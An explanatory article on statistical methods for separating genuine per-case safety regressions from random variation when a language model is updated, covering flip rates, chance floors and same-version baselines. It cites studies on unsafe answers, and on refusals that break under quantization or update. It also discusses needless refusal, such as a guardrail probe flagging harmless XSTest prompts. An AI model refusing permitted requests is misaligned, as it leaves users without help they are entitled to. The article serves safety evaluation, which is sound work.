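# Telling real safety regressions on individual cases from random variation when a language model is updated

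## What does it mean for a new version to become less safe on one case?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies often replace the models they run. The replacement may be a newly trained model, a copy of the old one with some further training (fine-tuning), or a compressed copy that costs less to run. Before switching, evaluators usually give both models the same set of test prompts, label each answer safe or unsafe, and compare the share of safe answers. In software engineering, a *regression* is a fault in something that used to work. Likewise, a safety regression is a prompt that the old model handled safely and the new one does not.

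An average across prompts can hide regressions, because improvements on other prompts offset them. Checking each prompt separately avoids this problem, but a language model's output is partly random, so the same model can give a safe answer to a prompt once and an unsafe answer the next time. When an answer goes from safe to unsafe after an update, an evaluator still has to work out whether the update caused the change.

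### From prompt to verdict

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Because every token depends on the ones before it, early draws can strongly affect the rest of the answer. For example, the answer to a dangerous request will probably be a refusal if it opens with "Sorry", but probably not if it opens with "Sure".

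The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model is choosing only between "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 2 points higher. At T = 1 the model picks "Sure" about 12% of the time, and at T = 0.5 less than 2% of the time. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called *greedy decoding*, or temperature zero. Even greedy answers can vary because of rounding in the hardware.

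A *seed* is the number from which the software generates its sequence of random draws. Reusing the seed should reproduce the answer, but on a hosted service it doesn't always do so. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service makes a "best effort" to return the same response when the seed is fixed, and it uses a random seed by default. Using the same seed also doesn't make two versions comparable, because the same draws can select different tokens when the probabilities differ.

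Testers cannot change the temperature on some recent models, so they cannot lower it to reduce randomness in the responses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameter whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5.

In the last step, a *grader*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads the answer and labels it. The label depends on the grader's instructions as well as on the answer. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and used a language model to sort the answers into refusal, partial help and full compliance. One request for harmful instructions, run 20 times across four temperatures, produced 3 refusals,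 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The share of unsafe answers to that request is 40% if partial help counts as safe and 85% if it counts as unsafe.

The failure rate on a whole test set also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each on Gemma 3N, a small Google model. The model failed on 5.4% of answers when only harmful content counted as failure, and on 19.5% when any failure to refuse counted too.

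### The unsafe probability of a case

A *case* is one fixed test prompt or scenario, together with its settings and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's words), given to both versions. A reworded prompt counts as a new case, because rewording may change whether the answer is safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested five paraphrases of each dual-use request (one with both harmless and harmful uses). On average, a quarter of these sets drew both safe and unsafe answers, though some of that variation may be chance.

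A *version* is one state of a model as served, including the product around it, which also shapes the model's answers. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions, which clinicians had rated for risk, to five chatbots. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use. On one very-high-risk question, Claude answered directly in all 100 API runs and in none of the 100 app runs. Testing an old version through one route and a new version through the other would therefore mostly measure the effect of the route. OpenAI lets developers pin a *GPT-6 Astra* snapshot, a fixed copy meant to keep behaviour consistent. Consumer apps offer no such option, and Cantor and colleagues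 point out that they change often and without notice.

With all of this held constant, we can describe the case with one number, its *unsafe probability* p, which is the chance that a given version answers it unsafely. Broadwater treats each answer as a Bernoulli trial, a toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability p. Cantor and colleagues likewise model the number of direct answers in 100 runs as Binomial(100, p). Both assume that runs are independent, which is an approximation. Broadwater warns that repeated answers from a live service may be correlated, which would make error margins look too small.

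Measured values of p are often at or near 0 or 1, but many fall in between. When Cantor's team ran GPT-5.3 through the API 100 times per question, all 100 answers were of the same type on 22 of the 30 questions and mixed on the other eight. The model answered directly 43 times out of 100 when asked whether suicide may ever be justified. Two runs of that question on the same version would disagree about half the time.

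Image generators show the same spread. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested 256 prompts with 16 seeds each and found that 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% produced one for some seeds only, and 2% produced one for every seed. A test that samples one output per prompt would record each prompt in the 40% group as either safe or unsafe, depending on the seed.

### Observed flips and genuine reversals

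An *observed flip* is a case whose recorded verdict differs between two runs, whatever the cause. A *genuine reversal* is a case whose p changed between versions by more than some stated amount. The definition includes this minimum because almost any retraining shifts probabilities slightly, and few people would care about a move from 0.010 to 0.012.

In a hypothetical test, the old and new versions each answer the same 1,000 cases once. Each version gives 20 unsafe answers, but only five cases get an unsafe answer from both.

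| | New version: safe | New version: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: safe | 965 | 15 | 980 |
| Old version: unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Both versions score 2% unsafe, so the average has not changed. But 15 cases appeared to get worse (*safe-to-unsafe flips*) and 15 appeared to get better. How many of these 30 changes are real rather than random variation?

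Suppose that every p is either 0 or 1. Then five cases are always unsafe in both versions, 15 went from never unsafe to always unsafe, and 15 went the other way. All 30 flips are real, and repeating the test would give the same table every time.

Suppose instead that the update changed nothing. Eighty cases have p = 0.25 under both versions, and the other 920 have p = 0. On average, each version gives 80 × 0.25 = 20 unsafe answers, both versions are unsafe on 80 × 0.25² = 5 cases, and 80 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 15 cases flip in each direction. This gives the same expected table as before, even though none of the flips comes from a change in p.

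Any mixture of these two situations also fits the table, so the table can't show how many reversals are genuine. It shows little more than that the unsafe answers cluster on certain cases. If all 1,000 cases had p = 0.02, two runs would share fewer than one unsafe case on average. An evaluator needs repeated answers to tell the situations apart. Comparing two runs of the old version would show no flips if every p is 0 or 1, and around 30 if the flips come from the 80 unstable cases.

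A test can also miss a real regression. Suppose the probability p that a case gets an unsafe answer rises from 0.05 to 0.40. With one answer from each version, there is a 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% chance that both are safe and the test shows no change. There is a 38% chance of a safe-to-unsafe flip and a 3% chance that the case appears to improve. If 10,000 users send that prompt, the expected number of unsafe answers rises from 500 to 4,000.

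Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean* that, on accuracy tests, a flip may be within a model's noise, and the probability of a correct answer may change a good deal without a flip. Comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, Cacioli found that a net gain of 1.6 points came from much larger gains and losses that mostly cancelled out. Both models have 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study tested whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe.

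The suicide questions are closer to a safety example. 404 Media reported that in October 2024 researchers put the same 30 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. According to PsyPost, none of the three directly answered a very-high-risk question in any run. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached through the same Amazon service as its predecessor, directly answered three of the six very-high-risk questions 90, 99 and 100 times out of 100. It never directly answered the other three.

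Sampling luck cannot plausibly explain a change from 0 in 100 to 99 in 100. The grader changed from people to a language model, but the model's grades matched human coders' grades on 57 of 60 very-high-risk answers, so grading error is an unlikely explanation. The request settings may also have differed. On balance, this looks like a real change on three cases. It is less clear whether the new answers were more dangerous, because Cantor and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was direct and did not rate its severity.

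### When one case matters and when the average is enough

How much a reversal on one case matters depends on how often users send that case and how much harm an unsafe answer does. Let w_i, the weight of case i, be the product of these two quantities, and let p_i be the probability that a version answers the case unsafely. The expected harm from that version is the sum of w_i × p_i. If all the weights are equal, the sum depends only on the average p, and 15 cases that got worse cancel 15 that got better by the same amount.

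Broadwater uses this simplification to estimate the number of failures in deployment, multiplying the number of queries by the average failure probability. This is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a shopping assistant that sometimes break a mild content rule, provided the test prompts resemble what customers send.

The weights are often far from equal. One request for help making a nerve agent can outweigh hundreds of prompts that draw rude jokes. Other cases matter because of their history. If a developer has already seen a failure, repaired it and said so publicly, its return means the repair did not hold, whatever happened to the other 999 prompts. Similarly, if a company has promised a regulator or a customer that its product will never do a certain thing, better behaviour elsewhere does not keep the promise. Courts also deal with single cases, and a chatbot's average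 score has little bearing on what it told one person. In August 2025, for example, the Associated Press reported on a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over one user's suicide (Ortutay, 2025).

If operators could predict which cases an update will break, they could send the high-stakes ones to a human reviewer or back to the old version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) proposes this use and tests possible warning signs on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but finds none that works everywhere.

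### Refusal and safety are different measurements

Many safety tests count refusals because they are easy to recognise. This works tolerably for requests that nobody should fulfil, but badly for others. One of the 30 questions came from a person who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Grok answered it directly in all 100 API runs and in none of the 100 app runs. Cantor and colleagues regard a direct answer that points to crisis resources as clinically appropriate here, and they warn that refusing to engage may itself do harm. By that standard, a grader that equates refusal with safety would wrongly rate the app as the safer version on this case.

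A model can also stay safe without refusing, for instance by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous part. *OpenSafeIntent* shows that these safe answers differ in how useful they are, so an update can make a case worse for the user without changing the safety verdict.

Reversals towards needless refusal need their own test cases, made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The same reasoning applies, with p now standing for the chance that the version wrongly refuses. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a closely related experiment on a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. The probe and its threshold stayed fixed while the underlying model changed from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small open-weight models from Microsoft. The probe then flagged the safe prompts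 in XSTest, a standard test for excessive caution, about 2.2 times as often as before. That figure does not include Phi's own refusals. But in a product that blocks whatever the probe flags, users would experience the extra flags as refusals, so the version as served would be worse on those cases.

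## How are flips between versions counted, and which cases flip?

The usual way of counting regressions on individual cases comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers, programs that give each image one label from a fixed list. It called an image a *negative flip* if the old classifier labelled it correctly and the new one got it wrong, and a *positive flip* if only the new classifier was correct. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images.

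Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network design that differed only in their random starting values. Both copies scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was the correct one on half of those images, swapping one copy for the other would turn 5.2% of all the images from right to wrong and leave the score unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

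Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used BERT, a small language model they trained to choose labels rather than write text. Retraining it with a new random seed turned 2.3% to 4.2% of cases from right to wrong on four tasks. On a set of paired questions from the website Quora, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but turned 2.8% of cases from right to wrong.

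In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the negative flip rate to large language models. They fine-tuned successive open-weight releases for the same task and compared the results. Between the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the questions were negative flips. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%, and only 2.5% of the questions were negative flips. They generally found more negative flips when the two versions were close in accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, since Phi 1 had few correct answers to lose and Phi 1.5 made fewer errors.

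### Two denominators

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Let N be the number of cases, R the number that the old version got right, and F the number of those that the new version gets wrong.

- Rate over all cases = F / N
- Rate over old-correct cases = F / R

The number of cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong can be divided by N, the number of test cases, or by R, the number the old version got right. The first rate is the chance that a randomly chosen test case has broken, and the second is the chance that a case which used to work has broken. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy, so the two differ most when the old version was often wrong.

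Yan, Xie and Echterhoff divide by N, while Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu divide by R in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Sheng and Lu's counts on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, allow both calculations. They tested small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Old version right | Negative flips | Over all cases | Over old-correct cases |
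|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 7.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 9.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 7.2% | 24.7% |

The old-correct rate is 2.4 to 3.6 times as high as the all-cases rate. The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking, since the Mistral update looks better than the Qwen2 update over all cases but worse over old-correct cases. In an extreme example from Echterhoff's team, Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Phi 1.5 failed 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved, which is 2.0% of the whole set.

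The two rates are almost equal on a safety test that the old version nearly always passes, but they differ more on hard adversarial prompts, many of which the old version already answers unsafely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses the old-correct form for this reason. It tests models whose working memory of the conversation is stored in fewer bits, and reports the share of earlier refusals that turn into compliance, so prompts that the model never refused cannot lower the rate. Counting only earlier refusals makes the sample smaller, and one of the paper's prompt sets, on privacy, has only 21 prompts to begin with. If the original model refused all 21 and one of those refusals turned into compliance, the rate would be 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 23%.

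### How many of the new errors are regressions?

A negative flip rate can never exceed the new version's error rate, so a low figure may only mean that the test is easy. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore divided one by the other:

Negative flip impact = negative flip rate over all cases / new error rate

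Negative flip impact is the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make. One test used software that turns a request to a voice assistant into a structured command. A larger underlying model raised the share of fully correct commands from 85.7% to 87.0%. The negative flip rate was only 3.3%, but the negative flip impact was 25%, meaning the old version had correctly handled one in four of the commands that the new version got wrong.

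The same division helps interpret the main result of *MUSCLE*. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an add-on that moves the new model's output towards the old model's wherever the new model would be wrong. On HellaSwag, it cut the negative flip rate of the Llama update by 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. But accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, and negative flip impact fell only from 38% to 30%. About half of the fall in the negative flip rate came from making fewer errors overall.

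Yan and colleagues compared the measured negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent, which is the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. For two small networks with error rates of about 30%, the expected rate is 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%. The measured rate was 6.4%, less than a third of that, because separately trained networks tend to fail on the same images.

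### Flips in both directions

A compressed copy of a model is supposed to behave like the original, so an improvement is also a sign of drift. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right together. They studied several kinds of compression, mainly *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The table shows some of their results on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. The last two columns can be calculated from the others, because the change in accuracy equals the positive flips minus the negative flips.

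| Compressed copy | Change in accuracy (points) | Two-way flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | −2.36 | 13.62% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −0.78 | 5.65% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Yi 6B, 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | 0.00 | 3.62% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit weights only (GPTQ) | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Damage to a model repairs nearly as many answers as it breaks. This seems odd because each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so random damage should mostly hurt. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and its second most probable. In the 70B model, the margin averaged 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong, so wrong answers are easier to change.

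The original model answered 63.2% of questions correctly. The 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of those answers, so 3.2% of all questions went from right to wrong. The original was wrong on the other 36.8%, and the copy changed 13.2% of those answers, or 4.9% of all questions. About half of those changes were to the right answer, which nearly offset the loss.

The two-way count excludes answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Including them raises the figure for this copy from 5.65% to 8.08%.

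Flips were more common when the model had to write out its reasoning. An 8-bit copy of Command R+, a larger model from Cohere, scored 69.5% on school mathematics, the same as the original, but 12.4% of the verdicts differed. Dutta and colleagues treat such numbers as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make the model worse for a given use.

### From right and wrong to safe and unsafe

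These measures can be used for safety by replacing "right" with "safe" and "wrong" with "unsafe". The table shows their values for the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, in which each version gives 20 unsafe answers and 15 cases flip in each direction.

| Measure | Safety form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, all cases | Safe-to-unsafe flips / all cases | 15 / 1,000 = 1.5% |
| Negative flip rate, old-correct | Safe-to-unsafe flips / cases the old version answered safely | 15 / 980 = 1.53% |
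| Negative flip impact | Safe-to-unsafe flips / all unsafe answers from the new version | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Two-way flips, or *churn* | Flips in either direction / all cases | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |

People who see only the 1.5% figure will probably worry less than people who see that 75% of the new version's unsafe answers are new. Publishing the full two-by-two table avoids this problem because readers can calculate every measure from it. A churn rate alone is the least informative measure for safety, since 3% could mean 15 flips in each direction or 30 cases that all became unsafe. Evaluators should report the two directions separately because unsafe-to-safe flips are usually what the developer wanted from an upgrade.

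Partial answers are harder to handle because all of these measures require a yes-or-no verdict. Larsen's three labels are refusal, partial help and full compliance. Counting partial help as safe misses moves from refusal to partial help, while counting it as unsafe misses moves from partial help to full compliance, which may be the more dangerous change. An evaluator can compute the flips under both rules or report the full three-by-three table of old and new labels.

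Echterhoff and colleagues offer two other approaches, which they designed for quality, not safety. One counts every case where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old answer, even if the old one was wrong too. A safety version would catch an answer that stays unsafe but becomes unsafe in a different way. The other gives each answer a numerical score S and takes the difference for case i:

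D_i = S(new answer) − S(old answer)

The evaluator then reports the share of cases with D_i below zero and the average size of those drops. Replacing S with a severity scale would let this method handle partial answers directly, but it needs a minimum size for a drop to count. When Echterhoff's team scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, the average rose slightly from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Many of those drops may have been too small for a reader to notice.

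Graders can also score an answer in parts, as Cai and colleagues did with software that analyses grammar. One of their updates broke the analysis of 3.8% of whole sentences and 2.1% of individual words. For a dangerous request, a grader could list the key pieces of information, such as materials, quantities and steps, and count those that are in the new version's answer but not the old one's. Each case would need expert work to produce the list.

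### Close calls flip most often

Top margins suggest where to look for flips: among the cases that the old version only just got right. *Reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the preferred ones, give a precise form of this idea. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines what happens when such a model compares two answers before and after quantization. Let m be the difference between the two scores in the original model. If quantization adds bell-shaped random error with standard deviation σ to that difference, the chance that the preference reverses is

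P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. A tie flips half the time. A margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ about 2%.

Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. In every combination, the formula predicted more total flips than occurred, so it is better used as a cautious estimate than an exact one. Even with this overestimate, the formula predicts that most comparisons within two σ will keep their verdict.

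Some evidence suggests that refusals behave similarly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared 4-bit models with models that had random noise added to their parameters, looking at the first token of the answer. The refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest in the original model. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so quantization affected refusals more than random noise would.

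Retraining can change a model much more than compression does, and close calls then explain less about which cases flip. Yan and colleagues found that images with negative flips had fairly high uncertainty, but so did many images that did not flip. Xie and colleagues found flips that clustered by subject. They generated 500 sentence pairs by replacing an adjective with a synonym, and their old BERT model got all of them right. Five larger replacement models, trained with different seeds, failed 77% of the pairs on average. The models tended to pass or fail nearly every case in such a group, so one safe-to-unsafe flip is a reason to test closely related cases.

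### Can warning signs predict which cases will break?

Sheng and Lu tested this on real updates. Besides the five pairs in the table above, they included Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate check on a much larger jump in ability. They used six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs). Each version answered each question once, with greedy decoding and Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off.

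They computed seven signals. Three describe a single version:

- *Confidence* is the probability of the chosen option or, for written answers, the average log-probability per token.
- *Logit margin* is the gap between the raw scores of the top two options.
- *Attention entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt.

The other four compare the two versions on the same text:

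- *Output divergence* is the distance between their probabilities for the answer options.
- *Likelihood drift* is the difference between the probabilities they give to the same written answer, averaged per token on a log scale.
- *Token divergence* is the distance between their next-token probabilities, averaged over an answer and limited to the 50 likeliest tokens.
- *Representation drift* is the angle-based distance between their internal states.

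A signal can look useful only because it repeats what confidence already shows, so Sheng and Lu used an *added-value test*. They fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict flips from the new version's confidence, using only cases that the old version got right. They then added one signal to the model and measured how much the AUROC improved on cases not used for fitting. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

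On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the old version's margin and attention entropy rarely added anything. One form of output divergence scored 0.94 or higher, but that result is nearly circular. If the old answer was right, any change is a negative flip, so the signal mostly detects that the answer has changed. Sheng and Lu leave output divergence out of their main comparison.

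Confidence alone was usually enough on the easier mathematics set, GSM8K. On the harder MATH set, likelihood drift added 0.06 to 0.08 in three of the five updates and almost nothing in the other two. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped most often on code, but the results there are based on few flips. For Gemma on HumanEval, which had 17 flips among 67 programs, confidence scored 0.42, worse than guessing, and token divergence added 0.34. For Mistral, which had 10 flips, likelihood drift made the predictions worse. Combining several signals seldom beat the best single one.

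No signal predicted flips reliably in every comparison, including how difficult a case was for the old version. The old version's low confidence ranked flips well on MMLU-Pro, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval. In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, however, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, with a score of 0.30.

The MMLU-Pro scores also depend on knowing which old answers were right, and an operator often does not know this. Without that filter, the score for the new version's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, and these cannot be negative flips. The score for likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval for the Qwen2 update.

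Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the best of three examples, Gemma on HumanEval, this repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no net gain, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. They chose the signal for each example after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

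No one has tested whether any of this holds for safety. The labels record whether answers are correct, and each comes from one greedy answer per version. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not offer for closed models. For now, an operator has no good reason to assume that a model that confidently refuses a request will still refuse it after an update.

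### One answer per version

Each image classifier that Yan and colleagues studied gives the same photo the same label every time, apart from rounding effects, so a flip between two versions reflects a difference between the networks. Researchers later applied the same formulas to chatbots, but a chatbot that samples its words can change its verdict without any update.

None of the measures in this section can detect that. The hypothetical safety test could give the same expected counts if the update had changed nothing, and 75% of the new version's unsafe answers would still look like regressions. Adding more cases would make these figures more precise but wouldn't show how much of them is due to chance. A confidence interval computed across prompts also doesn't show how many flips would appear if the old version were run again. Cacioli's adaptation of the Reliable Change Index, a statistic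 that compares repeated answers, is one attempt to account for this chance variation.

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the label still comes from a single answer. If the old version gave the right option a probability of 0.41 and a wrong option 0.40, moving one percentage point from the right option to the wrong one is enough to produce a negative flip. A question where the new version gives the wrong option nearly all the probability gets the same label.

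## How many flips appear when the model has not changed?

An evaluator who runs the same cases through one version twice will usually find that some verdicts differ. None of these flips can be a regression, because the version hasn't changed. The expected number of such flips is the *chance floor*. A comparison of two versions has to produce more flips than this before the excess can be evidence about the update.

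### The chance floor

Take one case with unsafe probability p. A safe-to-unsafe flip needs a safe answer in the first run, which has probability 1 − p, and an unsafe answer in the second, which has probability p. If the two answers are independent,

P(safe-to-unsafe flip) = p(1 − p)

The opposite flip is equally likely, so the two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at p = 0.5, where half of all repeats disagree.

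*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a real case in between. With its temperature at zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in a later one. This drop could be due to chance. If the true refusal rate was 22.5% in both rounds, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. With that refusal rate, any two runs would disagree 35% of the time.

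For a whole test, the expected number of false safe-to-unsafe flips is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases. Here is a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases in which nothing changes between runs:

| Cases | p | Unsafe answers per run | Safe-to-unsafe flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | | about 36 | about 22 |

So the evaluator should expect about 22 cases that seem to have become unsafe and another 22 that seem to have become safe, a churn of 4.5%. The number that seem to have become unsafe will vary, usually between 14 and 31. More than half of the flips come from the 50 least stable cases.

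The floor depends on how p is spread across the cases as well as on its average:

average of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average unsafe probability and Var(p) is its variance across cases. A published safety score gives only p̄, which sets an upper limit on the floor. In this example the limit is about 35 flips in each direction.

### Running each version against itself

Evaluators cannot observe p directly, but they can run one version twice and count the disagreements to get a *same-version baseline*. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study whether medical AI agents treat patients differently when only the demographic description changes. The same algebra also applies to a change of version.

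Let p be a case's unsafe probability under the old version and q its unsafe probability under the new one. With one answer from each, the chance that they disagree is

D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The old version disagrees with itself with probability 2p(1 − p), and the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two is

W = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting W from D leaves

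D − W = p² − 2pq + q² = (q − p)²

Averaged over all cases, the disagreement between versions minus the average disagreement within them equals the mean squared change in p.

Suppose two versions disagree on 6% of cases, while the old version disagrees with itself on 4% and the new one on 4.6%. Subtracting the average within-version disagreement of 4.3% from 6% leaves 1.7%. The square root of 0.017 is about 0.13, so the root-mean-square change in unsafe probability is about 13 percentage points. The same 1.7% could arise if every case moved by about 13 points, or if 17 cases in 1,000 went from never unsafe to always unsafe while the rest stayed the same. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as regressions.

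Small changes in p are hard to detect from the flip rate because they are squared. If p rises by 0.1 on every case, the squared changes add only one percentage point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence that nothing changed.

An evaluator needs to rerun both the old and the new version to measure how often each one's results flip by chance. Suppose a case's probability of an unsafe response falls from 0.3 to 0 after an update. Two runs of the old version would differ 42% of the time, but a run of the old version and a run of the new one would differ only 30% of the time. An evaluator who used only the old version's flip rate as the baseline would therefore find fewer flips between versions than the baseline predicts. Versions can also differ a lot in stability. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reran language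 models that grade other models' work and checked which items each one ranked in its top 30%. The flip rate was 38% for an old Mistral grader and 2.7% for its replacement.

On some accuracy tests, most of the disagreement between models is sampling noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated variation caused by resampling answers from variation caused by lasting differences between two models on particular questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from lasting differences was typically less than half the standard error from resampling. Squaring both figures shows that chance would account for more than four-fifths of the disagreements between single answers from two models with similar scores. These results come from pairs of different models solving mathematics problems, not from successive versions of one model.

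### Why two answers are enough for the total but not for one case

Two answers per case from each version are enough to do the subtraction. The share of cases where the two old answers disagree estimates the old version's baseline, and the new version's baseline is estimated the same way. D is calculated from the four possible pairs of one old and one new answer in each case.

The estimate for any single case is imprecise, but the errors mostly cancel over 1,000 cases. With the mix of cases in the table above and no real change, the estimated mean squared change would be within 0.7 percentage points of zero about 95% of the time, so a result of 1.7 points would be well outside that range.

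On one case, the same calculation can give only three results. It gives 1 if both old answers are safe and both new ones are unsafe, or the reverse. It gives −0.5 if each version produced one safe and one unsafe answer, even though a squared change cannot be negative. Otherwise it gives 0.

Even the most suspicious pattern, two safe answers before the update and two unsafe ones after, happens by chance. A case with p = 0.5 under both versions has a 1 in 16 chance of producing it. Across the 1,000 unchanged cases in the example, about four would show this pattern. An evaluator could be confident that the update changed some cases without knowing which ones.

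The baseline is also an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results from 14 models (5.4%) changed between two runs, but cautions that this is only one comparison. Using this rate as a baseline also assumes that the service did not change between runs. Evaluators can reduce the risk from such changes by alternating requests to the old and new versions over the same period, so that any change affects both.

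### How often small models change their refusals

Larsen provides some of the most detailed safety measurements. The study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers.

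Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Across all 20 answers per prompt, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Those answers were generated at four different temperatures, but a product normally runs at one. The table gives the rates for five answers at a fixed temperature, and the last column gives an estimate of how often two answers would disagree.

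| Model | Flips, T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Two answers disagree, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 9–10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 11–12% |
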